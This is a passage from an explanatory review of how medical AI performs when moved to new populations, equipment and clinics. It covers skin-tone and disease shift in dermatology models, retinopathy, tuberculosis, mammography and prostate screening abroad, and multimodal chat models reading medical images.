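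The researchers measured the effect of unfamiliar diseases by comparing scores on eight kinds of mole and tumour with scores on SCIN, a collection of photographs from American users of Google Search. According to *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024), tumours and other growths make up less than 5% of SCIN, and rashes and infections make up most of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of skin tone as the gap on DDI between the best-scoring and worst-scoring of three skin-tone groups.

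| Model | Moles and tumours (8 categories) | SCIN (7 categories) | Drop | Tone gap on DDI (2 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The cancer model's performance fell three times as much on unfamiliar diseases as it did between skin tones. The models also did worst on different skin tones, the cancer model on the lightest and DINOv3 on the darkest.

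An obvious objection is that a model trained to name cancers will naturally fail to name rashes. Kunwor and colleagues therefore used a measure that involves no classifier. For each image they found the ten others with the most similar features and counted how many had the same label. This share is the neighbour purity. Common categories score well on it by luck, so they subtracted the purity expected from random neighbours:

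lift = average neighbour purity − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of images in category i. The cancer model had a lift of 0.42 on moles and tumours but 0.06 on SCIN, so its features barely grouped the unfamiliar conditions. On SCIN, the lift was 0.23 for DermLIP, 0.16 for DINOv3 and 0.14 for MONET.

Surprisingly, DINOv3, which had no special training in dermatology, beat a network trained on skin. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that the network, by training on cancers, learned to discard details that don't help tell a melanoma from a mole, even though some of them distinguish eczema from ringworm. DINOv3 did not have this training, so it would not have learned to discard them.

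This is plausible, but the difference in cameras could also explain it. The cancer model was trained on dermoscopic close-ups, while SCIN consists of ordinary snapshots, which are much closer to DINOv3's training images. The two networks also differ in design and in the amount of training data. A fairer control would be the cancer network before its cancer training, when it had been trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. If that version did better on SCIN, the cancer training must have reduced the network's performance there.

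The most practical result is that DermLIP and MONET did slightly better with ten labelled examples of each of the seven SCIN categories than with the full training set (0.41 against 0.36 for DermLIP, and 0.39 against 0.34 for MONET). The cancer model reached only 0.19 with ten examples per category, and guessing would score 0.14. A clinic could label 70 of its own photographs in a day or two, so it seems better to start from a broad skin model than to try to improve a narrow one. But a model that scores 0.41 still gets most categories mostly wrong, and it isn't clear why fewer examples should give better results.

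### Does disease really matter more?

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the change in diseases mattered more than skin tone in all four models, but their results support this strongly only for the cancer model. DermLIP's drop is about the same size as its skin tone gap, and DINOv3's drop is smaller than its gap.

The comparison also favours the disease explanation because the tasks have different numbers of categories, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge. Guessing scores 0.125 with eight categories, 0.14 with seven and 0.5 with two, so a score has much less room to fall on the tone test. One correction is to measure how far a model gets from guessing to perfection:

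adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The drops then become 0.49 for the cancer model and 0.20 to 0.22 for the other three. The tone gaps double, to 0.28 for the cancer model and DermLIP, 0.20 for MONET and 0.36 for DINOv3. By this measure, skin tone matters more than disease for DermLIP and DINOv3.

That still doesn't establish skin tone as the explanation, because the measured gaps between tones may be mostly noise. Each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and about a quarter of DDI's images show cancers. The gap is the best of three groups' scores minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and chance differences will make even a model that is equally accurate on every tone appear to have one. For a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on every tone, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.11. The measured gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are therefore consistent with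 either no true gap or a serious one. DINOv3's interval, for example, runs from 0.05 to 0.31.

If gaps of this size are real, they matter to patients. With two categories, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a gap of 0.10 could mean that a model misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in one group than in the other, while correctly clearing the same share of people without cancer in both.

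The two tests don't isolate the effects of skin tone and disease either. DDI has far more rare cancers on dark skin than on light skin, and the move from dermoscopic archives to SCIN changes the camera as well as the diseases. DDI and SCIN are both American, so neither shows what would happen in Malawi.

A test on tumours may also understate the effect of skin tone for a medical reason. Redness is a main sign of many rashes, and Daneshjou and colleagues note that it is hard to capture in photographs of dark skin. Skin tone could therefore matter a great deal for recognising eczema even if it matters little for telling a cancer from a mole. None of these studies compares the same rash on light and dark skin.

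### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

All of this evidence sorts people by Fitzpatrick type. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the scale in 1975 to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I, skin that always burns and never tans, to type VI, skin that almost never burns. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned how valid and repeatable it is.

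A photograph doesn't show how easily someone burns, so annotators guess the Fitzpatrick type from skin colour. In SCIN, people's self-reported types often differed from the ones dermatologists assigned. Types V and VI also cover a wide range of browns, so a collection can look diverse on the Fitzpatrick scale and contain hardly any very dark skin. On the newer Monk scale, which has ten shades, fewer than 1.5% of the people in SCIN had one of the three darkest. The Monk scale also involves guesswork, since annotators in two parts of the world gave different shades to the same SCIN images.

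Mislabelled skin types tend to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. If 15% of the people in each of two groups belong in the other, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 14. Fitzpatrick17k, a widely used collection of 16,577 images, has errors in more than 30% of its labels, according to *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026). It also contains many near-copies, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) kept only 11,394 images after removing them.

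Measuring the colour by computer seems more objective. The usual measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is how yellow it is. A higher angle means lighter skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) used this method to estimate that types V and VI make up 7.9% of 17,728 images from ISIC, the largest dermoscopic archive. But lighting changes the result. *CAMEO* (2026) stopped using the angle because the images it had sorted as dark showed shadows, hair and dark lesions instead of dark skin. The true share of types V and VI in ISIC may therefore be lower than 7.9%.

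The contrast between a lesion and the skin around it might be a better thing to measure than skin tone. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) sorted DDI's images by this contrast and found that models did better when it was strong. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) tested models that trace a lesion's outline, and their performance followed contrast more closely than overall skin tone. A pale lesion on light skin could therefore be as hard to outline as a dark one on dark skin. That study's image archives contain few dark-skinned patients, so it can't show whether contrast explains the whole performance gap between light and dark skin.

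### A dataset that could settle the question

To separate skin tone from disease, researchers need the same diseases on both light and dark skin. The idea is easiest to see in a simple model of a right answer:

log-odds of a right answer = a_d + b·t + c_d·t

Here t is 0 for light skin and 1 for dark skin, a_d is how easy disease d is to recognise on light skin, b is the average effect of dark skin, and c_d is any extra effect of dark skin for disease d. If a collection has cancers only on light skin and infections only on dark skin, many combinations of a, b and c fit equally well, and no statistical method can identify the correct one.

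The collection should therefore include tumours, rashes and infections, each on the full range of skin tones. Researchers should photograph everyone in the same clinics with the same kinds of phone, and record skin colour from unaffected skin under controlled light. They should confirm tumours by biopsy and rashes by examination and follow-up, because dermatologists judging from photographs are themselves less reliable on dark skin. At the earlier estimate of about 200 ill patients per group, covering ten diseases in two tone groups would take about 4,000 patients.

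Some existing collections are nearly that large. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,901 phone photographs of 1,653 patients in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. Local dermatologists diagnosed eczema, fungal infections, scabies and other conditions in person. A network trained on these images had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 on skin type III, 0.66 on IV, 0.70 on V and 0.73 on VI, so accuracy did not fall steadily as skin got darker.

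Age seemed to matter more. A network trained only on patients over 16 scored 0.43 on the whole test set, while one trained on the same number of images from all ages scored 0.68. The mix of diseases could explain this gap, since children and adults tend to have different conditions, but so could physical differences between them. PASSION has no patients with skin types I or II, so it can't show how the same network would perform on light skin.

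*DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues) describes 5,450 photographs of 3,002 patients in South India, with 245 diagnoses and skin-tone labels on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. It covers the broadest range of diseases of any of these non-Western collections. But most of the patients have mid-range skin tones, and the main results don't give accuracy by tone. The best network was right 70% of the time, but its balanced accuracy across eight disease groups was only 45%, because it did badly on the rarer groups. MIND-the-SKIN, a West African collection, covers tropical diseases that the others mostly lack. *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) used 1,731 of its photographs, which show leprosy, Buruli ulcers, yaws, scabies and mycetoma.

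No collection found so far from India or Africa shows the same diseases on both light and dark skin. Pooling an African collection with a European one would supply both, but the camera, clinic and labelling would then differ along with skin tone. It would be better to collect the pictures in a city whose clinics see patients of every skin tone, such as London or São Paulo. Researchers there would have to look hard for scabies and fungal infections on light skin and for melanoma on dark skin, because an ordinary sample would include almost none of these cases.

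## Moving a screening model to another country

When a screening programme buys a model from abroad, the model is used on different patients, with different machines and by different staff. Four kinds of screening have produced enough evidence to start separating the effects of these three changes.

### Diabetic eye disease in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. When Google began testing its screening model in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. The model could produce a result in under ten minutes.

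*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier test on stored Thai photographs, in which the model had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease. But that test used only photographs clear enough to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's model in 11 Thai clinics. The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic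 on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload every picture, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited screening to ten patients in two hours.

The researchers changed the rules during the study, which helped without any change to the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the unreadable photographs alongside the patients' records, so that only people who needed the trip had to make it.

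The model remained accurate in clinics too. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and its specificity was almost identical to theirs.

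These two results are compatible because the model recognised disease in Thai eyes but needed better photographs than a busy clinic could always take. The accuracy figure also leaves out some of the inconvenience. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unreadable photographs or poor eyesight, and the study excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph.

### What followed in India

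Brant and colleagues checked the same model after it had screened about 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. They drew a random sample of about 400 photographs each quarter, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. In 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, the model's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The model missed four severe cases, but it graded them as moderate, which still led to a referral.

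This is a success, but a weak test of population shift, because Google's training data included photographs from three groups of Indian hospital patients. The sample also left out photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree, which were probably the hardest.

The model still rejected 20.9% of the Indian photographs as unreadable, about the same share as in Thailand. The graders rejected 13.1%, so the model rejected at least 351 photographs that people could read. This happened even though staff were taking up to three pictures of each eye and using drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed.

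The rejection rate depends partly on the patients. The model rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, perhaps because older people more often have cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina. At these rates, a clinic where two thirds of patients were over 60 could expect the model to reject about 27% of its photographs, even with the same cameras and staff.

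Other companies' models have performed less well when moved to another country. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested three commercial products on 250 people in North India (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One product reported disease in 89% of eyes, while the graders found it in 27%. A fourth product, which had American approval, was withdrawn from the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

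The researchers chose the best of the three, had its maker improve it, and installed it at a health centre in Punjab. They sealed a room's windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen without drops. The software now had the opposite fault from Google's and accepted almost everything, including nearly all of the 50 eyes that the graders found unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts.

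The abstract gives the software's sensitivity for any retinopathy in Punjab as 99.6%. That can't be right, because the software reported disease in only 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. Sensitivity and specificity seem to be swapped in the paper's table, which would make the true sensitivity about 65%. The reported sensitivity of 78.9% for disease serious enough to refer looks sound.

Only 9 of the 64 people referred are known to have seen a doctor, and five of those went to places that offered no eye care. Many of the others said it was harvest time. The researchers could reach only 28 of the 64 by phone, so a few more may have gone. The share of ill people who reach a doctor is roughly

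a × [(1 − u) × s + u × r]

where u is the share of ill people whose photographs the model rejects, s is its sensitivity on the rest, r is the share of rejected patients whom the clinic refers, and a is the share of referred patients who go. If u is 20%, s is 95%, r is 100% and a is 14%, about 13% of ill people get seen. A perfect model would raise this to 14%. Doubling attendance would raise it to 27%.

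Instant screening results may improve attendance at follow-up appointments. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a follow-up appointment as those in a comparison group. That benefit could easily outweigh the loss of a few points of sensitivity. Google and its partners plan 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, so attendance in those programmes will affect many people.

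### One tuberculosis threshold, two countries

Several companies sell software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. People who score above a threshold then have a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria in what they cough up. In 2021 the World Health Organization said programmes could use such software instead of a human reader for anyone aged 15 or over. It did not set a single threshold for all programmes.

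In the same year, Qin and colleagues compared five products from several countries on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who had all also had a sputum test. All five products did better than the local radiologists, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.91. Using them to decide who needed a sputum test could have halved the number of tests while still finding more than 90% of people with tuberculosis. All five did worse on people over 60 and on people who had had tuberculosis before. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like new disease.

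The right threshold depends on who gets an X-ray. People who visit a clinic with a bad cough tend to have advanced disease and high scores. A house-to-house survey also finds people who don't yet feel ill, and their X-rays may show very little. Scars and other lung diseases raise the scores of people without tuberculosis, and a different X-ray machine could shift everyone's scores.

Suppose the software gives scores from 0 to 100. In country A it screens clinic patients, of whom 10% have tuberculosis. Ill people there score 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the others score 35, also with a standard deviation of 15. In country B it screens whole villages, where 1% are ill. Ill people score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the others score 20, with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve,

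sensitivity = Φ((average score of ill people − threshold) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a threshold of 50, this gives Φ(1.67), or 95%, in country A, and Φ(0.5), or 69%, in country B. The table shows what happens to 10,000 people in each country, and what changes if each sets its own threshold to reach a sensitivity of 90%.

| Country | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sputum tests | Patients missed |
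|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clinics) | 50 | 95% | 84% | 2,380 | 48 |
| A (clinics) | 56 | 90% | 92% | 1,620 | 103 |
| B (villages) | 50 | 69% | 98% | 290 | 31 |
| B (villages) | 34 | 90% | 82% | 1,830 | 10 |

Country B could find 21 more patients by lowering its threshold, but it would need about 1,500 extra sputum tests, or roughly 70 for each additional patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the country's budget and on how many people each untreated patient would infect, so the manufacturer can't make the decision for it.

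The WHO therefore advises programmes to set the threshold locally, and in 2021 it published a toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. The basic method is a small study in which staff X-ray people from the population they intend to screen, record the scores, and give sputum tests to people with low scores as well as high ones. They can then work out how many patients each threshold would find and how many tests it would require.

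Testing every low scorer is expensive, but testing none of them would leave the missed patients uncounted. A compromise is to test a random tenth of the low scorers and count each patient found among them ten times. If country B found 90 patients who scored above 34 and one in its sample of the rest, it would estimate that screening missed 10 patients, for a sensitivity of 90%. With two in the sample the estimate would fall to 82%, and with none it would rise to 100%, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

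A threshold can also go out of date when the company updates its software. In a 2024 study, Qin and colleagues compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in a South African survey, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The best two had AUROCs of about 0.9 and the worst fell below 0.8. The appropriate threshold differed between products and between versions of the same product. A programme that installs an update and keeps its old threshold may miss more patients than before, even if the new version is better.

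### What the Swedish breast trial can tell other countries

The best evidence for AI in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, with no more false alarms than two radiologists working without it, who detected 73.8%.

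Sensitivity here means D / (D + I), where D is the number of cancers found at screening and I is the number of "interval" cancers found before the next appointment. This figure depends on how often a country invites women for screening. England screens every three years, which leaves more time for cancers to appear between appointments. If the longer wait doubled the number of interval cancers and nothing else changed, sensitivity would fall from 80.5% to 67%, even with the same software and equally good radiologists.

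In the Swedish results, interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula, for sensitivity to rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, screening must also have found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. Some of the additional women diagnosed will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had slow cancers that would never have harmed them. The balance could be different in a country whose women are younger or have never been screened.

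Swedish screening also had a high standard before the trial, with two radiologists normally reading each mammogram. In the trial, the software helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram alone, so the same software would serve a different purpose. The trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, so it can't show how well that product would work with other machines, or how well other products would work with that machine.

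An encouraging 2025 study by Eisemann and colleagues covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use a different AI product. Those who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those who didn't found 5.7, with no increase in the number of women called back. Radiologists weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of women may have differed, but the direction matches the Swedish result.

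A single model has also worked well in a country where it was not trained. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google trained a version of their model only on British mammograms and tested it on American ones. It found more of the cancers than the American radiologists had, and raised fewer false alarms. But almost all the images in the study came from one manufacturer's machines, so the test involved new patients but little new equipment.

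A Scottish study suggests that equipment can matter more than the population. De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI on three years of mammograms from one region. With the manufacturer's threshold, the AI would have called back 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the radiologists had called back. Setting the threshold locally brought the AI's figure down to 13%. After a software upgrade to the hospital's mammography machines, the share the AI would have called back roughly tripled. The women lived in the same region and the AI hadn't changed, so the upgrade is the obvious cause. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the AI would have flagged 91% of the cancers that the radiologists had found.

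### Prostate scans from around the world

In October 2026, news reports described a model that matched experts at finding prostate cancer on MRI scans from many countries, as long as the scans were good. The reports covered SCARLET-1, a study by Saha and colleagues in *Radiology*. The researchers trained the model on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries, including China, Vietnam and Kenya. They then tested it on scans from three trials at hospitals whose scans were not in the training data (Hall, 2026, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*; Yesil, 2026, *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*).

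| Trial | Who was scanned | Patients | AUROC | Agreement with recorded diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Men with suspected cancer, 11 countries | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| STHLM3-MRI | Screening in Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | Screening in the London area | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% |

In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) decided in advance to count the model as matching experts if it agreed with the recorded diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. They estimated the radiologist's rate of agreement from an earlier experiment, in which 62 radiologists read 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans. The estimate for PRIME was 67.4%.

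Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a man whose scan looks clear, so about a third of the men in PRIME, and well over half in the two screening trials, had no biopsy to show whether the scan had missed a cancer. For these men, SCARLET-1 used the opinion of at least two expert radiologists as the diagnosis. A tumour that both the model and the experts missed therefore counted as agreement. This makes SCARLET-1 good evidence that the model reads foreign scans much as experts do, but much weaker evidence about how many cancers both miss.

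Yesil also reports that the AUROC was below 0.80 at 28% of the 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%, and attributes this variation to scan quality. Chance could explain most of it. The 476 men in PRIME came from about 20 hospitals, an average of about 24 each. If a third of them had cancer and the model's true AUROC were 0.86 everywhere, the standard error at each hospital would be about 0.09. The measured AUROC would then be below 0.80 at roughly a quarter of the hospitals and 0.90 or more at a third.

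The direct comparison by scan quality is more convincing. The AUROC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones, while age, ethnicity and other patient traits shifted it by only about 0.02. That suggests equipment and technique matter more than patient traits. But the Stockholm trial didn't record ethnicity, so the ethnicity comparison uses data from fewer than 900 men, and none of the test hospitals was in Africa.

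Even with good scans, the same threshold, which favoured specificity, had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies in two cities. In Stockholm, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists and reduced unnecessary biopsies by 19%. Doctors in Stockholm used a blood test to decide who needed a scan, while in London the scan was one of the first tests. The scanners also differed, and radiologists may have been more cautious in one city than in the other, so the study can't show which of these differences caused the reversal.

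### Telling patients, machines and routines apart

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of equipment is to scan the same person on two machines. In *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) did this with men who had a prostate scan elsewhere and then another at the researchers' own hospital. The model's performance on the outside scans was modest. It found more suspicious areas when the diffusion-weighted images, one part of the scan, were of better quality. The time between scans complicates the comparison because a tumour can grow, and the model did better on cancers when the gap was shorter.

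With such pairs, researchers can separate the loss in performance caused by equipment from the loss caused by differences between patients. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% in the country where it was built and 75% in the new one. If it reaches 86% when the new country's patients are scanned on the original type of machine, then about 11 of the 15 lost points come from the equipment and 4 from the patients. This method works for MRI and eye photographs because repeating them does no harm. It would be wrong to expose patients to a second dose of X-rays just to test software, so breast and tuberculosis programmes have to rely on unplanned comparisons like the Scottish upgrade, or compare the months before and after a clinic replaces its machine.

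Differences between patients can affect a model's performance considerably, even when the equipment changes little. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of another prostate product on 600 men. The product's AUROC was 0.81 overall but significantly lower for men under active surveillance, whose doctors are monitoring a known low-risk cancer. A country that scans many such men could get worse results than one that scans few, even with identical scanners.

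Staff routines are often the easiest thing to fix. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics. Some of the primary care pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains, a problem that a new model would not have solved. In Punjab, the software and the graders agreed on image quality no better than chance in the first month (κ = 0), but after four and a half months κ had reached 0.74. Duggal and colleagues credit the optometrist, who had learned to take better pictures.

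## Multimodal chat models reading medical images

Patients and doctors now show medical images to chat models, which developers built for general use rather than diagnosis. A screening programme knows which disease its software looks for and can choose a threshold that suits its patients, but someone who photographs a rash and asks ChatGPT about it has neither advantage.

Population shift is hard to identify in a multimodal chat model because outsiders usually don't know its source population, and its target population is anyone with an internet connection. Researchers can compare the model's accuracy on two groups of patients, but they can only guess which group was underrepresented in the training data.

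A chat model also writes words instead of giving a score, so there is no threshold to lower. A user could make a rough score by asking the same question 20 times. If the model answered "pneumonia" 14 times, the score would be 0.7. But the score would depend on the wording, since "Is this normal?" and "Could this be cancer?" can lead to different answers. A study that asks each question once gets a single sensitivity and specificity, which may not hold if the question is worded differently.

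Studies of these models report three findings that are easy to confuse. A model may read everyone's skin photographs badly, read light skin well but dark skin badly, or change its diagnosis of the same photograph when the user writes that the patient is Black. Only the second, a difference in accuracy between groups of real patients, can be evidence of population shift. The third is a different problem, which the user may be able to avoid by not mentioning race.

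### Ten models at a Johannesburg hospital

The largest test in a hospital outside the rich countries comes from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a public hospital in Johannesburg, South Africa. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models patients' histories, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 patients. The researchers picked 139 of them largely at random and the other 161 because the models disagreed strongly with the ward's diagnosis.

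Three chat models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 against the specialists' diagnosis. Their scores were about a point lower than the specialists' scores, but they ranked the answers similarly. GPT-5.1 did best, with 3.36 for diagnosis and 3.50 for safety. The weakest model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 2.91 and 2.98, and the ward doctors scored 2.72 and 2.54. The ward doctors also came last on the mostly random cases. About 10% of GPT-5.1's answers scored low enough to count as a serious risk to the patient, compared with more than 20% of the ward doctors' answers.

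This is good evidence that the models could help in a busy public hospital. The size of their lead over the ward doctors is less certain, because the doctors were working under pressure and not writing for graders. Their notes often left out the list of alternative diagnoses, which counted toward the overall score.

This result is much weaker evidence that the models can read scans, because they also had the radiologists' reports. The researchers had first accidentally supplied the reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. When they repeated the test with reports 512 pixels wide, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28 and GPT-5 Mini's from 3.05 to 3.26, while Claude 4.1 Opus's stayed the same. The average gain was about 6%. The models had the scans both times, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a scan's resolution. It suggests that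 a hospital without radiologists would get somewhat worse results.

The two Claude models accepted at most 100 images per case and answered only about 65% of cases, while Google's models answered nearly all.

The study is a form of local validation for this hospital. It doesn't measure the effect of population shift, because it has no second hospital for comparison and its main results don't compare groups of patients.

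### Answering without looking

Chat models can often answer a question about a medical picture without using the picture. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,579 picture questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions, asking each question with and without its images. Removing the images lowered the accuracy of leading commercial models by only 5.7 points on the physicians' exam, but by 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam.

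The type of picture explains much of the difference. Nearly half of the physicians' picture questions show X-rays or other scans, and the text often describes the patient well enough to suggest the diagnosis. Across all the exams, the commercial models got 68.1% of the questions with scans right without seeing the scans. The pictures in the nurses' questions are nearly all charts and tables, whose numbers a model can't guess. The 39.8 points are probably based on just 36 questions, since the nurses' scores are all multiples of one thirty-sixth. GPT-5 got 92.3% of the physicians' picture questions right, but that score is weak evidence of how well it would read Japanese patients' scans.

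Swapping an image is a stricter test than removing it, because a model that uses the image should change its answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the Boston collection, then replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was right. Four systems used the image but still kept about half of the answers that had been correct before the swap. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image. A medical model that received only the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that had the X-rays.

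The problem extends beyond medicine. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without any images, and often described pictures they had never received. Its measure is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them would have a mirage score of 31%, so part of the 70% to 80% may be luck.

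A user can't tell whether a model has used the image from how firmly it sticks to its answer. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) paired 60 questions from Italy's exam for doctors, chosen because they require the image, with either the real image or a blank one. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used the same method with 60 Italian exam questions, then challenged the model's answers. When told falsely that others agreed on a different answer, the model gave up 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When the challenge expressed only vague doubt, it gave up 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. Nearly all the changes made the answers worse, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor way to check a diagnosis.

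Reliance on text can also hide a gap between populations. Suppose a model can answer a share t of the questions from the text alone, and reads the picture correctly for a share v of the rest. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t) × v

If a model can answer 70% of questions from the text alone for both groups (t), and uses the picture to answer 60% of the rest correctly for light skin and 40% for dark skin (v), its accuracy is 88% for light skin and 82% for dark skin. A 20-point gap in reading pictures shows up as only 6 points. A fair test should therefore include every question with and without the picture, and compare how much the picture helps in each group.

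### Hard cases and second opinions

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven newer systems in the form that patients use. The systems were ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. They were tested on 32 real cases, mostly involving bones and joints, each chosen because it contained something likely to mislead a model, such as an easily missed second fracture. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and 19 other doctors reviewed the grades.

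Only 47 of the 224 answers passed, and none of the failed answers expressed any doubt. The best two systems passed 8 cases each and the worst two passed 5 each, a difference that chance could explain. All seven systems failed the case of a 73-year-old woman whose replaced knee hurt after a fall. Most diagnosed a fracture near the implant, some in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, and two recommended an operation she didn't need.

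These results don't show how often the systems fail on ordinary patients, because the researchers picked hard cases. They also didn't ask doctors to answer the same questions. The researchers may charge developers for tests on the 28 cases they have kept private, which gives them a financial interest in a benchmark that models fail.

The systems tended to fail on the same cases. All seven failed the same 11 cases, while independent errors at these pass rates would have produced about six such cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Any two systems got the same verdict 74.4% of the time on average, which implies that when one was wrong, another was right only about 16% of the time, compared with about 21% if their errors were independent.

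Some overlap in errors is expected because some cases are harder for everyone, but a patient with one of these cases gains little by asking a second chatbot. The shared errors could also fall mostly on certain groups of patients, as with the two older skin-cancer models on dark skin, but ClinEdge doesn't test this.

Six of the patients appeared twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute these differences to the question format. Chance may also have contributed, because each system answered each version only once, and the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different dates.

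### Skin photographs from a real hospital

Chat models diagnose skin disease less accurately from hospital photographs than from public image collections. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models on three public collections and on photographs from 5,811 dermatology consultations at Yale. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the model's top three. A chat model marked the answers, and dermatologists checked a sample and found its marks reliable. The table gives results for the best commercial model and the best open one.

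| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN | 48.6% | 39.5% |
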